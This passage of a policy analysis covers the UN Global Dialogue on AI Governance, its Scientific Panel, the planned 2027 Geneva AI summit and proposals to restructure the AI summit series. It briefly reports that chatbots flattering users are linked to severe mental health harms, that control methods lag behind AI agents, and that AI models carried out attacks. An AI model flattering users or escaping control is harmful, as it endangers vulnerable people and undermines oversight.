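- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Advanced AI is not listed by name, although the first subject could include it. The Assembly also limited both the Dialogue and the panel to non-military AI.

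Governments provided no new money. They asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for instance by funding travel for delegates from developing countries. Two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, ran the secretariat for the first session. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, and their small missions did much of the preparation. Tammsaar thanked three colleagues who had worked on the preparation for 249 days, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the closing day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

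### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot join, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

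The Panel must publish one report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue. Governments therefore start their discussion with a common set of findings, as they did at the summits with the International AI Safety Report. The Panel can also issue shorter briefs on particular themes, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

The Panel published its preliminary report in the week before the Geneva session. According to Brookings, its central argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, from technical progress to effects on jobs, culture and democracy. The Panel warned that reliable methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities, which is the finding closest to the summits' original concerns.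 It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence. That is a sensible rule for scientists who report to 193 governments, and the resolution requires their reports to be "non-prescriptive" anyway. However, it leaves the policy response to the Dialogue, which cannot decide anything either. At the summits, governments could issue a declaration or companies could make promises in response to the evidence within the same two days.

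The Panel's independence is also in dispute. Two days after the Panel presented its findings, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues published a critique, listed by Brookings, whose title says the preliminary report does not establish that independence. The disclosure rules offer some protection, and the limit on how many members can share an employer makes it hard for one company to dominate, but neither prevents disagreement about which evidence the members chose to include.

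### Does the Dialogue meet only once more?

Some participants in the discussion that Brookings helped run in July 2026 believed that the Panel had a three-year remit, while the Dialogue was due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. If they were right, it would be reckless to end the summits in favour of the Dialogue.

The resolution doesn't support this reading. The three years are the term of the Panel's members. The Assembly set no end date for the Panel itself or for the Dialogue, which it decided to hold "annually". It named venues only for 2026 and 2027, which probably explains the misunderstanding. The resolution lets the Assembly decide whether both bodies continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

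The Assembly "may" take that decision but does not have to. If the review ended without agreement, the yearly mandate would arguably still stand, and the Dialogue would return to Geneva in 2028 under the alternation rule. Switzerland will hold its summit in June 2027, before governments have reviewed the Dialogue, so a decision in Geneva to replace the summits with the Dialogue would rely on a forum whose own future was undecided.

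### Who came to Geneva

The first session took place on 6–7 July 2026, and the published attendance figures differ. In his closing speech, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants representing nearly 170 member states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same 4,200 people but "more than 170 countries". Later figures are lower. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, also gives 163 and puts the number of participants at more than 3,000.

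The higher figures most likely count the people and countries that registered, and the lower ones count those that attended. If so, the best estimate is that 163 countries attended. That leaves 30 member states absent but is about 45 more than attended the New Delhi summit. More than 60 ministers came. The presidents of Iceland and Estonia also took part, but the large AI powers sent no one of that rank.

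Some people who had the right to attend could not get there. The head of an African lawyers' organisation, who co-chaired the session on human rights, told the closing plenary that two participants, whom she named, were absent because they could not get visas. She said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to come, while some others had spent €200. She gave no source for these figures, but the difference is plausible. The travel fund that might reduce it depends on donations.

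### Four themes and 43 speakers

The co-chairs grouped the Assembly's seven subjects under four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries that have it and those that don't, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Each theme had its own session, and two people from each session reported back to the plenary.

The reports on the first two themes were mostly about access. Gabon's digital minister advised governments to use AI wisely rather than race to be first, and argued that most of the gains would come from adapting large systems to local needs. In the session on the AI divide, participants described gaps in infrastructure, funding, skills and language. One of its co-chairs counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words over three hours. That is about 280 words each, enough for a short statement but not for much of an exchange.

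The session on safety came closest to the Bletchley agenda. Its co-chairs reported support for shared methods of evaluating AI systems, for reporting incidents across borders, and for making clear who is responsible when an AI agent acts with little supervision. They wanted rules that could adapt as systems became more autonomous. Neither mentioned the risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul.

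The human rights session dealt with children, the cost of defending rights online, artists and AI workers, who were not there to speak for themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the Dialogue with broader priorities. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, lists them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

### Capacity or safety first

The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. In about 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July, but people who write to a new forum are likely to want it to survive.

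This split matters for the summits because governments, not the other groups, will decide what the Dialogue becomes. Many governments see help with AI as a condition for accepting rules on it. Indonesia's communications minister summed this up in Geneva as "capacity before compliance". The minister from the Maldives asked the countries leading in AI to make the technology a bridge instead of a wall. A forum where such governments are the majority will probably treat advanced AI as one theme among several, as France did at the Paris summit.

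Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, told the closing panel that the two aims belong together. He pointed to the Panel's finding that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems. These countries are exposed to the risks whether or not they have a say. This is a good argument for capacity-building that trains people to test AI systems. It is a weaker argument for the connectivity, electricity and devices that a minister from Senegal asked for, which his country needs for many reasons besides AI.

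### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas where views were converging, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first was that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second was that divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills still determine who benefits. The third was that human rights, above all the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

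Advanced AI is not one of the four areas. Two months earlier, Tammsaar had told the closing plenary that the Panel's message was "sobering", because AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to verify and govern them. The Panel's warning was prominent at the meeting, but it did not become a separate point of agreement between governments. The co-chairs could report convergence only where they had heard it, and they acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

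They wanted more coherence among existing initiatives and described the UN, with its universal membership, as a distinctive place to work on it. They did not ask other forums to close.

### The case for moving the summits' work to the UN

AI systems cross borders easily, so a country can suffer from an accident or attack involving a system it neither built nor approved. That gives it a fair claim to a voice in the rules. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the UN's advantage over the G7, the OECD and the summits is its combination of political legitimacy and universal membership, with all countries on formally equal terms. Campaigners add that power within AI governance is unevenly distributed. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the choice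 of ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as an attempt to shift attention away from the usual Western countries.

Support for the Dialogue extends beyond the countries that other forums have left out. Germany's digital minister welcomed it warmly, and a European Commission official, speaking for all EU members, hoped it would lay a foundation for closer cooperation. Tallinn, who campaigns on extreme risks, called the UN the world's most legitimate organisation. He argued that commercial and geopolitical pressure makes companies feel unable to slow down, and that international cooperation could push them towards a safe pace. Others with his concerns have often preferred a small group of leading AI countries to the UN.

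The Dialogue would also be harder for one government to redirect. The summits' subject has changed with every host. The Dialogue's co-chairs change every year and choose topics within a list that the whole Assembly approved, so none of them can use the session to promote a national AI industry. Safe AI would stay on the programme even if it got less time. The Dialogue doesn't need a country to volunteer to pay for it, because it meets alongside an existing UN conference.

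In 2027 ministers can go to New York for the Dialogue on 3–4 May and to Geneva for the AI summit less than seven weeks later. Holding only the Dialogue would spare small delegations a trip and save the summit's host several million francs. But the Dialogue has much less time to spare than its participant numbers suggest. Its two days already have to cover the Panel's report, four themes and speeches from any government that wants to make one, and a summit agenda would have to fit into the same time.

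### Washington's distance

The US position is the most serious obstacle. The United States did not block the resolution in 2025 and it attended the first session, but it sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, while other governments sent ministers. According to Brookings, she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. US opposition to stronger institutions was clearer before the G20 ministers' meeting at Chapel Hill two months later, when a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to govern AI.

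The United States may therefore tolerate the Dialogue only while it remains weak. Two days of speeches and a summary barely constrain American policy, but a Dialogue that negotiated thresholds for advanced AI would be the sort of body the administration resists. The General Assembly can act by majority, so other governments could strengthen the Dialogue over American objections, but the resulting text would lack the support of the country whose companies build many of the leading systems. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

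### Speeches without decisions

According to the transcript of the Dialogue's second afternoon, ministers read prepared statements in turn, the chairs reminded delegates to email their texts, and the microphone cut off when speakers ran over. The ministers often disagreed, but the format gave them no way to settle anything. Indonesia's minister argued that a one-size-fits-all approach was neither realistic nor fair. Shortly afterwards, Austria's state secretary said that voluntary guidelines were not enough and called for a binding global framework. Russia's deputy minister complained that model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies restrict access to their technology.

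At Bletchley and Seoul, officials had to reconcile such differences before the leaders or ministers arrived, because there would be a text to sign. The texts were voluntary too, and governments later dropped some of what they had promised. But people could at least see which promises governments had dropped, whereas in Geneva they made no commitments that they could be accused of breaking.

Tallinn also criticized the Dialogue as too slow, because it meets once a year and he expected important developments in AI every quarter now, and later every month. The summits have the same problem. Sixteen months will separate the New Delhi and Geneva summits, compared with ten between the first two Dialogues, so a government that cares about frequency has little reason to prefer the summits as they now run.

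### Companies and armies

The companies that build AI can attend the Dialogue but have no special role in it. Before the session, Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* listed executives from Microsoft, Google and the Indian firm Infosys among the participants. Companies could speak in the discussions and join projects through an online partnerships page, but the programme included no part in which they made or reported on promises about their most capable systems.

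This is a larger gap than it would be in most areas of diplomacy because companies know far more than governments about the abilities and safety of their systems, as Tallinn noted, citing the Panel's findings. The resolution would allow companies to sign commitments alongside a UN session, as they did in Seoul, separately from the governments' declarations. But someone would have to negotiate the text with them, and host governments have had much larger teams for this than two small missions in New York.

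The Dialogue also cannot take up military subjects. It can discuss a criminal group that uses AI to design a pathogen, but not a national army that uses a similar system to choose targets. Many governments care about both. In Geneva, Iraq's minister asked that AI never become a tool for developing lethal weapons, and in his opening speech Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs' summary to include prohibitions on AI that uses lethal force or worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

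Excluding military AI probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since military powers rarely accept outside discussion of their weapons. But the most capable general-purpose systems often can't be separated into civilian and military versions. If the United States and China ever wanted to discuss how such systems behave in both settings, the Dialogue would first need a new mandate, while an AI summit would only need its host and guests to agree.

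### A coordinator instead of a replacement

The Dialogue's leaders do not claim that it should take over from other forums. In her closing speech, López said its task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them". Before the session, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* described the same purpose. The organisers built this idea into the programme with a final plenary called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", where speakers compared what the different discussions had produced.

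On this view, the summits could continue to negotiate on advanced AI, the OECD could keep collecting company reports, and the Dialogue would be where all countries hear what the others have done. One co-chair of the safety session proposed a shared minimum baseline built from existing texts, including the Hiroshima process and the pledges from the AI summits. She also wanted to connect the Panel's work with the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes, and to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes so that their evidence reached the right discussion.

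These suggestions fit the Dialogue's powers better than having it replace the summits. A government that would never let the UN set a threshold for its companies might still agree to report to the Dialogue on how it applies one. Small countries would have a single place to learn what the G7 or the summits had decided without them, and to object.

However, the UN has yet to show that it can coordinate its own AI work. At the Geneva session, officials presented an online catalogue of what UN bodies do on AI. It listed 623 projects to build countries' capacity, run by 66 UN entities, but only 87 of the projects involved more than one entity. The UN has less authority over the G7 and the summit hosts, which have no obligation to cooperate with it, and the Dialogue's co-chairs cannot require them to attend or submit a report.

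Coordination would also not fix the summits' main weaknesses. Nobody is now responsible for recording that governments have not delivered the Seoul thresholds, and the UN could usefully do that, but it could not make the next host put the thresholds on the agenda.

### The second session

The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be harder than the first because its success depends on governments agreeing on a written text, even a short one that creates no obligations. Under the resolution, the co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will then feed into the September review.

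In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and will lead the G20 in 2028, so its diplomats know what remains unresolved on advanced AI as well as anyone. But as co-chair Cha has to act for all member states, and most of their governments give priority to building capacity.

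One of several proposals for the co-chairs, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), suggests that they use the Panel's findings to guide both the consultations and the programme. The Panel has written about the control of autonomous systems, so that subject could then reach the agenda without a government sponsoring it. Besides its brief on child safety, the Panel has planned briefs on the environment and on how well different governance instruments work. The last of these could help governments compare voluntary promises with law.

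Namibia's minister instead wanted a flexible framework that countries without AI laws could adapt to their own circumstances. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, asked for a global minimum standard and a formal way for affected people to influence it. The civil society groups proposed that the co-chairs consult more widely at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on how the internet is run. The binding framework Austria wants would go furthest, but the consultation is unlikely to produce one because 193 governments must agree within a few months.

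A common understanding would be easiest to reach on child safety, because it was a recurring theme of the first session and G7 leaders had already agreed on a text. Advanced AI is harder, but the co-chairs could start with a limited statement, such as one saying that governments need independent ways to test the most capable systems. Even that would go further than the New Delhi Declaration. If governments that prefer to leave testing to the industry block the statement, there will be little reason at the September review to treat the Dialogue as a forum for advanced AI, the summits' original subject.

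## How close will the Geneva summit of June 2027 bring the series to the UN?

In June 2027 the AI summit will meet in Geneva, where many UN agencies are based, back to back with AI for Good. Switzerland will still set the guest list, budget and agenda, and the Global Dialogue will have met in New York about seven weeks earlier.

### What the Swiss government has decided

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, announced the dates at the Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August the cabinet set out two priorities, which are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither mentions advanced AI, though BAKOM describes the framework as open to new developments.

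UVEK leads the preparations with the foreign and economic departments, and Fabiola Gianotti coordinates the work. The Swiss Federal Council names no UN body among the organisers. It promises that companies and other sponsors helping to cover the cost of about CHF 6 million will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

Switzerland mainly wants AI ministers to attend, rather than heads of state and government. Rösti thinks this will make the discussions more concrete, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) ("Rösti wants AI summit as a framework for debate in Switzerland"). He may be right, but ministers also attend the Global Dialogue, so the Geneva summit will lose one of the features that distinguish the series from a UN meeting.

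ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry adviser who said that the name "Geneva AI Summit" fitted the country's neutrality. Earlier summits had "Safety", "Action" or "Impact" in their names, but this name doesn't include a purpose.

### Next to AI for Good, far from the Dialogue

The Global Dialogue and AI for Good were held in the same week in Geneva in July 2026. In 2027 the Dialogue moves to New York, and the AI summit replaces it alongside AI for Good.

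| Year | AI summit | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | New Delhi, February | Geneva, July |
| 2027 | Geneva, June | New York, May |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Geneva, if governments keep the Dialogue and its alternating venues |

The summit will therefore be in Geneva in 2027, the year the Dialogue moves elsewhere, and in the Emirates when the Dialogue is due back in Geneva. This mismatch looks accidental, because the General Assembly chose the Dialogue's venues in 2025, before Switzerland was chosen to host the summit.

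Swiss officials could use the seven weeks between New York and Geneva to build any common understandings from New York into the summit's declaration. But Rösti does not want ministers to negotiate anything unfinished, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) ("Albert Rösti continues to insist on minimal AI regulation"). His officials will therefore probably circulate a draft well before May. Governments would then be working on two AI texts at once, often through different ministries, and a government that lost an argument in New York could reopen it in Geneva.

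South Korea is well placed to limit the confusion. One of its diplomats co-chairs the New York session, and Switzerland plans to invite representatives of every country that has hosted an AI summit, including South Korea.

### What co-location can and cannot do

The clearest benefit is lower travel costs, since a delegate from a small ministry can attend both Geneva events on one trip, provided they do not overlap as the Geneva meetings did in July 2026. Attendees must still pay for that trip. In May 2026, participants in an online workshop on the summit asked Switzerland to fund travel for civil society groups and to help with visas, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The Initiative ran the workshop with an Indian research centre and BAKOM.

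The summit and AI for Good can also share some organisation. Switzerland co-hosts AI for Good with the ITU, NDTV reported, so the same officials can plan both meetings and use the same local services. Engineers, company executives and standards experts who come for AI for Good could arrive early or stay on to attend the summit. A third event, the PAIRS conference, will also run alongside, according to the organisers' description of the summit. This overlap is useful for a government that wants to discuss how to test AI systems, because many of the people who do the testing could be in Geneva.

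However, holding the meetings in the same place does not give them a shared mandate. The ITU's member states have no say in whom Switzerland invites or what it puts in the draft declaration. AI for Good produces no text negotiated by governments that could be merged with a summit declaration. Whatever ministers sign at Palexpo will not bind anyone at the UN, so the ITU will have no duty to check whether governments keep their promises, and the Dialogue's co-chairs will be free to ignore those promises.

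Governments could create a stronger link to the UN, and the venue would hardly matter. They could use the Geneva declaration to commit signatories to reporting on their promises at the 2028 Dialogue, or ask Switzerland to present the text to the UN review that begins in September 2027. Participants in the May workshop similarly proposed connecting summit commitments to the Dialogue, national AI strategies and human rights reporting.

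### Stable processes for whom?

At the May workshop, BAKOM told civil society groups that it wanted continuity for the summit series' work and results, without duplicating the Global Dialogue or AI for Good. Officials said they were considering how to institutionalise the series in a way that added value. By July, "stable and effective processes for global discussions on AI governance" had become an official aim of the summit, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026).

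These aims are in tension. A summit series with its own regular procedures would be easier to hold to its promises, but it would also be a more permanent rival to the Dialogue. Swiss officials have not explained which processes they mean, and their effect would depend largely on who ran them. The series would move closer to the UN if a UN office kept the record of summit promises, but it would become more independent if past, present and future hosts kept the record among themselves, even with a base in Geneva.

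People outside government have made more specific proposals. The workshop participants asked for a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. They accepted that a simple tracker might be the realistic place to start. In the consultations reported in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), stakeholders were also clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles nobody carries out.

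The Swiss plan for continuity relies mainly on the next host, the United Arab Emirates. Rösti told an industry forum in September that the goal was a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the Emirates' summit a year later. President Guy Parmelin had already spoken of working with the Emirates when he announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host a summit, according to Swissinfo (2026).

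The ministers at Seoul also relied on the next host, and the Paris summit ended without the risk thresholds the ministers had promised. Because the Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit, they will have a greater stake in its text than France had in the Seoul promises. But they will still set the agenda for their own summit in 2028, and the published Swiss plans don't tie them to a UN event that year.

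BAKOM told the workshop that Japan has also expressed interest in hosting. Since the Emirates will host in 2028, Japan would be a candidate for 2029 or later. Japan founded the Hiroshima AI Process, so a summit there might well bring the series closer to the G7 and the OECD. The connection with the UN could be limited to the Geneva summit.

### Hopes in Geneva and Bridgetown

The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, argued in an internal paper (2026) that the summit would strengthen Geneva, which was especially important given the current crisis of international organisations. Geneva's institutions have a similar interest. Digital Watch, an observatory based in the city, called in *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* for strengthening international organisations "rather than sidelining" them. BAKOM told the workshop that it intended to involve the Red Cross, the ITU and the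 UN bodies for labour, intellectual property and weather.

Meeting in Geneva could give the summit expertise that earlier hosts had to fly in, but it is less clear that the summit would strengthen the Dialogue. The Asian participants in the May workshop warned Switzerland against drawing energy away from the Dialogue, and the Latin American group described the growing number of overlapping AI processes as a governance problem in itself. Both groups still wanted the summit to happen and hoped Switzerland would use it to connect the other processes.

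The number of processes grew again in November 2026, when Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, helped to organise. The meeting had more than 250 participants and covered many of the same subjects as the Bletchley summit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments there for a common framework on AI risks within a year, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("Greatest transfer of power in human history"). He wanted independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. He proposed national approaches that work together rather than one set of rules for everyone.

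Explaining why small states care about AI governance, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an emergency switch to turn off the AI systems it buys. Switzerland has said that it wants developing countries to take part fully in AI, but an invitation to Geneva would give Barbados no vote on what the summit discusses. At the UN, Barbados has the same formal standing as the United States.

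Guterres also said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before taken part in a debate on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi summit five months earlier, which about 118 countries attended. The UN has 193 members, so roughly three dozen of the 111 must have been in New Delhi too. The UN does reach many countries, but the summits had already included more newcomers than he implied.

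Under Guterres's deadline, the UN's September review will fall in the same year as the Geneva summit. Switzerland could use its declaration to advance parts of his framework. But the hosts' closing text in Bridgetown was a political appeal with no firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung found no sign of support from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push the framework.

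### Will Geneva crowd out advanced AI?

Some people fear that it will, for several reasons. The Swiss priorities are broad, and AI for Good concentrates on practical uses of AI. Many of the civil society groups at the May workshop wanted the summit to give priority to surveillance, data taken without consent, and the energy and water that data centres use, as well as longer-term frontier risks. These subjects are serious, but a two-day summit has limited time to cover them.

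Rösti's own views add to the worry. At the September forum he said Switzerland favoured regulation as long as it was minimal. He argued that beyond the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed in 2025, companies should write their own guidelines for trustworthy use. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development so that people could understand the dangers better. Rösti welcomed this as a sign that the companies were building in some protection themselves. He reasoned that a company that causes serious harm also ruins its reputation. He did not suggest changing the summit's agenda in response to the calls.

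But that same month, soon after the attacks by AI models that came up at Chapel Hill, a group of 22 heads of state and government pressed for stricter international oversight of the most capable systems (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, "Three-point plan drawn up"). On 2 October, members of all the parliamentary groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, "Federal Councillor Rösti wants weak AI regulation"). They argued that being a good host was not enough and that the summit should aim for verifiable results (Swissinfo, *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, "Switzerland must put risks at the heart of the AI summit").

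The Swiss government's answers in November are the best evidence of how far it will go. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) ("Federal Council rejects first motion on the AI summit"), it opposed a motion from Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of parliament, who wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe AI risks. The government partly shared their concern.

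Six days later the Federal Council said it was willing to accept the cross-party motions, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* ("Federal Council accepts call for leadership on AI safety"). The motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards would be based on what the models can do. The motions also include support for an international network for independent testing and verification. The government gave no reasons for its decision, and the National Council still had to vote.

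The cross-party motions address the work left unfinished at Seoul more closely than anything governments signed in Paris or New Delhi. They also overlap considerably with what Guterres asked for in Bridgetown. If parliament adopts them, Switzerland will have to argue for safety standards as well as host the discussion, although other governments could still refuse. Rösti still prefers minimal regulation, and he could satisfy the motions even if he tried and failed to get standards agreed.

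Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who helped launch the cross-party motions, has a more ambitious plan. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* column, he proposes that Geneva become the place where the world negotiates rules for the most critical AI systems, as Basel has been for large banks for over fifty years. He says the government was hesitant at first but has become more ambitious, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

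His comparison also points away from the UN. The Basel banking rules come from a committee of central banks and supervisors, not from a UN body, and most countries had no part in writing them. A Geneva forum built on that model could be fast and expert, but it would be outside the UN despite being near its offices, and Mottley would still lack the seat she has asked for.

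## Does advanced AI need a forum of its own, and must it be the summits?

Supporters of the AI summits tend to conflate two claims: that governments need a place to deal with advanced AI separately from the rest of AI policy, and that the summits should be that place. A government can want a separate forum and still lose patience with the summits. In the autumn of 2026, several governments took up advanced AI again, but none did so through the summits.

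### The argument for a niche

Velasco made the case for a separate forum shortly before the Paris summit, in an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. She argued that to succeed in a crowded calendar, the series needed a subject and a format that no other forum offered. She recommended that the summits deal mainly with advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and plan their agendas around the work of the AI safety institutes.

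Velasco argued that busy leaders will skip a meeting whose organisers cannot explain what it adds. She also argued that hosts with small budgets can build on the previous summit if the subject stays the same, but not if they inherit a dozen topics. Most of what the first two summits achieved concerned advanced AI. Velasco accepted that a wider agenda gives neglected subjects more discussion and helps people see how topics connect, but she thought the drawbacks were greater.

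The most practical part of her proposal is its link to the safety institutes. The institutes supply the expertise, and a summit could help them agree on a research agenda, rules for exchanging data and ways of testing models. Later they might work on a joint plan for responding quickly to new risks.

In the Oxford memo of January 2025, Velasco and colleagues also argued that because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, the governments with authority over them could meet in one room and reach agreement more easily than the whole UN membership. Their example of a well-defined subject is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Protocol supports the point about scope, but it is an odd model for a small voluntary group because it is a binding treaty that every UN member has since joined.

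Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?*, published around the New Delhi summit, also favours small groups. The think tank said the summit was too crowded and had too many agendas. It wanted solutions developed in smaller settings and later spread through the big gatherings. This supports having a small forum, but not using the summits as that forum.

Velasco's central claim was that no other major forum focused on advanced AI. Nearly two years later, this is still largely true of regular intergovernmental meetings. The G7, the G20 and the UN all deal with AI more broadly. The network of safety institutes focuses on advanced AI, but ministers don't negotiate there. However, the claim now counts against the summits too, because they helped create this gap by dropping their own focus on advanced AI.

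Governments can't easily deal with advanced AI individually, which is a better argument for a dedicated forum than the mere absence of one. A model built in one country can do damage in any other, and a government that restrains its own developers may fear that others won't. Guterres warned in Bridgetown against a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). By contrast, when an employer uses AI to reject job applicants unfairly, the harm usually falls within one legal system, and national courts can deal with it.

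### Two tracks and sixteen seats

Velasco and colleagues weighed three scopes for the summits. The first was the safety of advanced AI alone, which they feared would look too negative. The second added the benefits of advanced AI, roughly as the Seoul summit did. The third also covered other AI topics, as France's summit did, and they worried that it would draw the summits into disputes such as how to regulate social media. They proposed splitting the summits in two, so that hosts could have their broad programme without losing the original subject.

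| | Track 1, the core | Track 2, the wider summit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of advanced AI | Public-interest uses of advanced AI and its effects on society |
| Governments | About 16 that meet agreed criteria | Many more, on the invitation of the host or the proposal of the core group |
| Agenda | A committee of the core governments | The host |
| Main result | A political declaration | Other projects and announcements |

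The criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, its authority over the companies that build the best systems, its pool of experts and its AI regulation. On that basis, the memo's possible members are Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

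Half of these 16 participants already sit in the G7, and 11 of the 15 countries belong to the OECD. Five EU members would have seats alongside the EU. No African or Latin American government is on the list, although Kenya belonged to the network of safety institutes when the memo came out. The list would be much shorter if the only criterion were authority over the leading developers, and a criterion broad enough to include Spain would make it hard to justify excluding Brazil.

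The list also conflicts with the memo's advice on hosts. Velasco and colleagues wanted neutral venues so that both leading AI powers would come, but under their plan only core members could bid to host. Switzerland, perhaps the most obvious neutral venue, is not among the 16.

The plan would leave the host some power to change the subject. The core governments would write a multi-year roadmap and set the Track 1 agenda, but each host would keep final authority over what its summit produced. A host with little interest in advanced AI could therefore let the core track meet and still publish something bland.

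The memo draws on a workshop in Oxford that included representatives of earlier summits' organisers. They knew what had gone wrong behind the scenes, which makes the practical advice more credible, but they were unlikely to conclude that the series should stop. Three of the 30 authors work at Chinese institutes, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. That is mildly encouraging for a plan that depends on Beijing, though the memo states that its authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

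In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues returned to the subject in *One Year Later*, with 14 authors. They wanted the next phase to concentrate on making the series a more mature institution, and they renewed four requests:

- two tracks of participation
- a more durable secretariat
- agendas that hosts coordinate with one another
- technical meetings to complement the summits

All four were in the 2025 memo. Two summits had taken place since, and the series still ran in the same informal way. The only change toward the memo's recommendations was that governments named hosts earlier. The memo recommended choosing them two years ahead, and by February 2026 governments had named the hosts for 2027 and 2028.

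Progress has been slow because only the governments that host summits have the power to change the system, and doing so would mean giving up some control. Velasco and colleagues recognised in 2025 that sustaining political will was a bigger problem than institutional design. The two-track plan has also become harder to introduce as the guest list has grown. After New Delhi, a host would have to tell about 100 governments that they no longer had a part in the main declaration.

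### A club of the powerful?

In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues anticipate the complaint that a small club of rich countries would make decisions for everyone else. They point out that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, and that Track 2 would be open to them. But this gives poorer countries a say on the benefits of AI and leaves decisions about its dangers to others, even though countries that don't build advanced systems also have reason to worry about those dangers.

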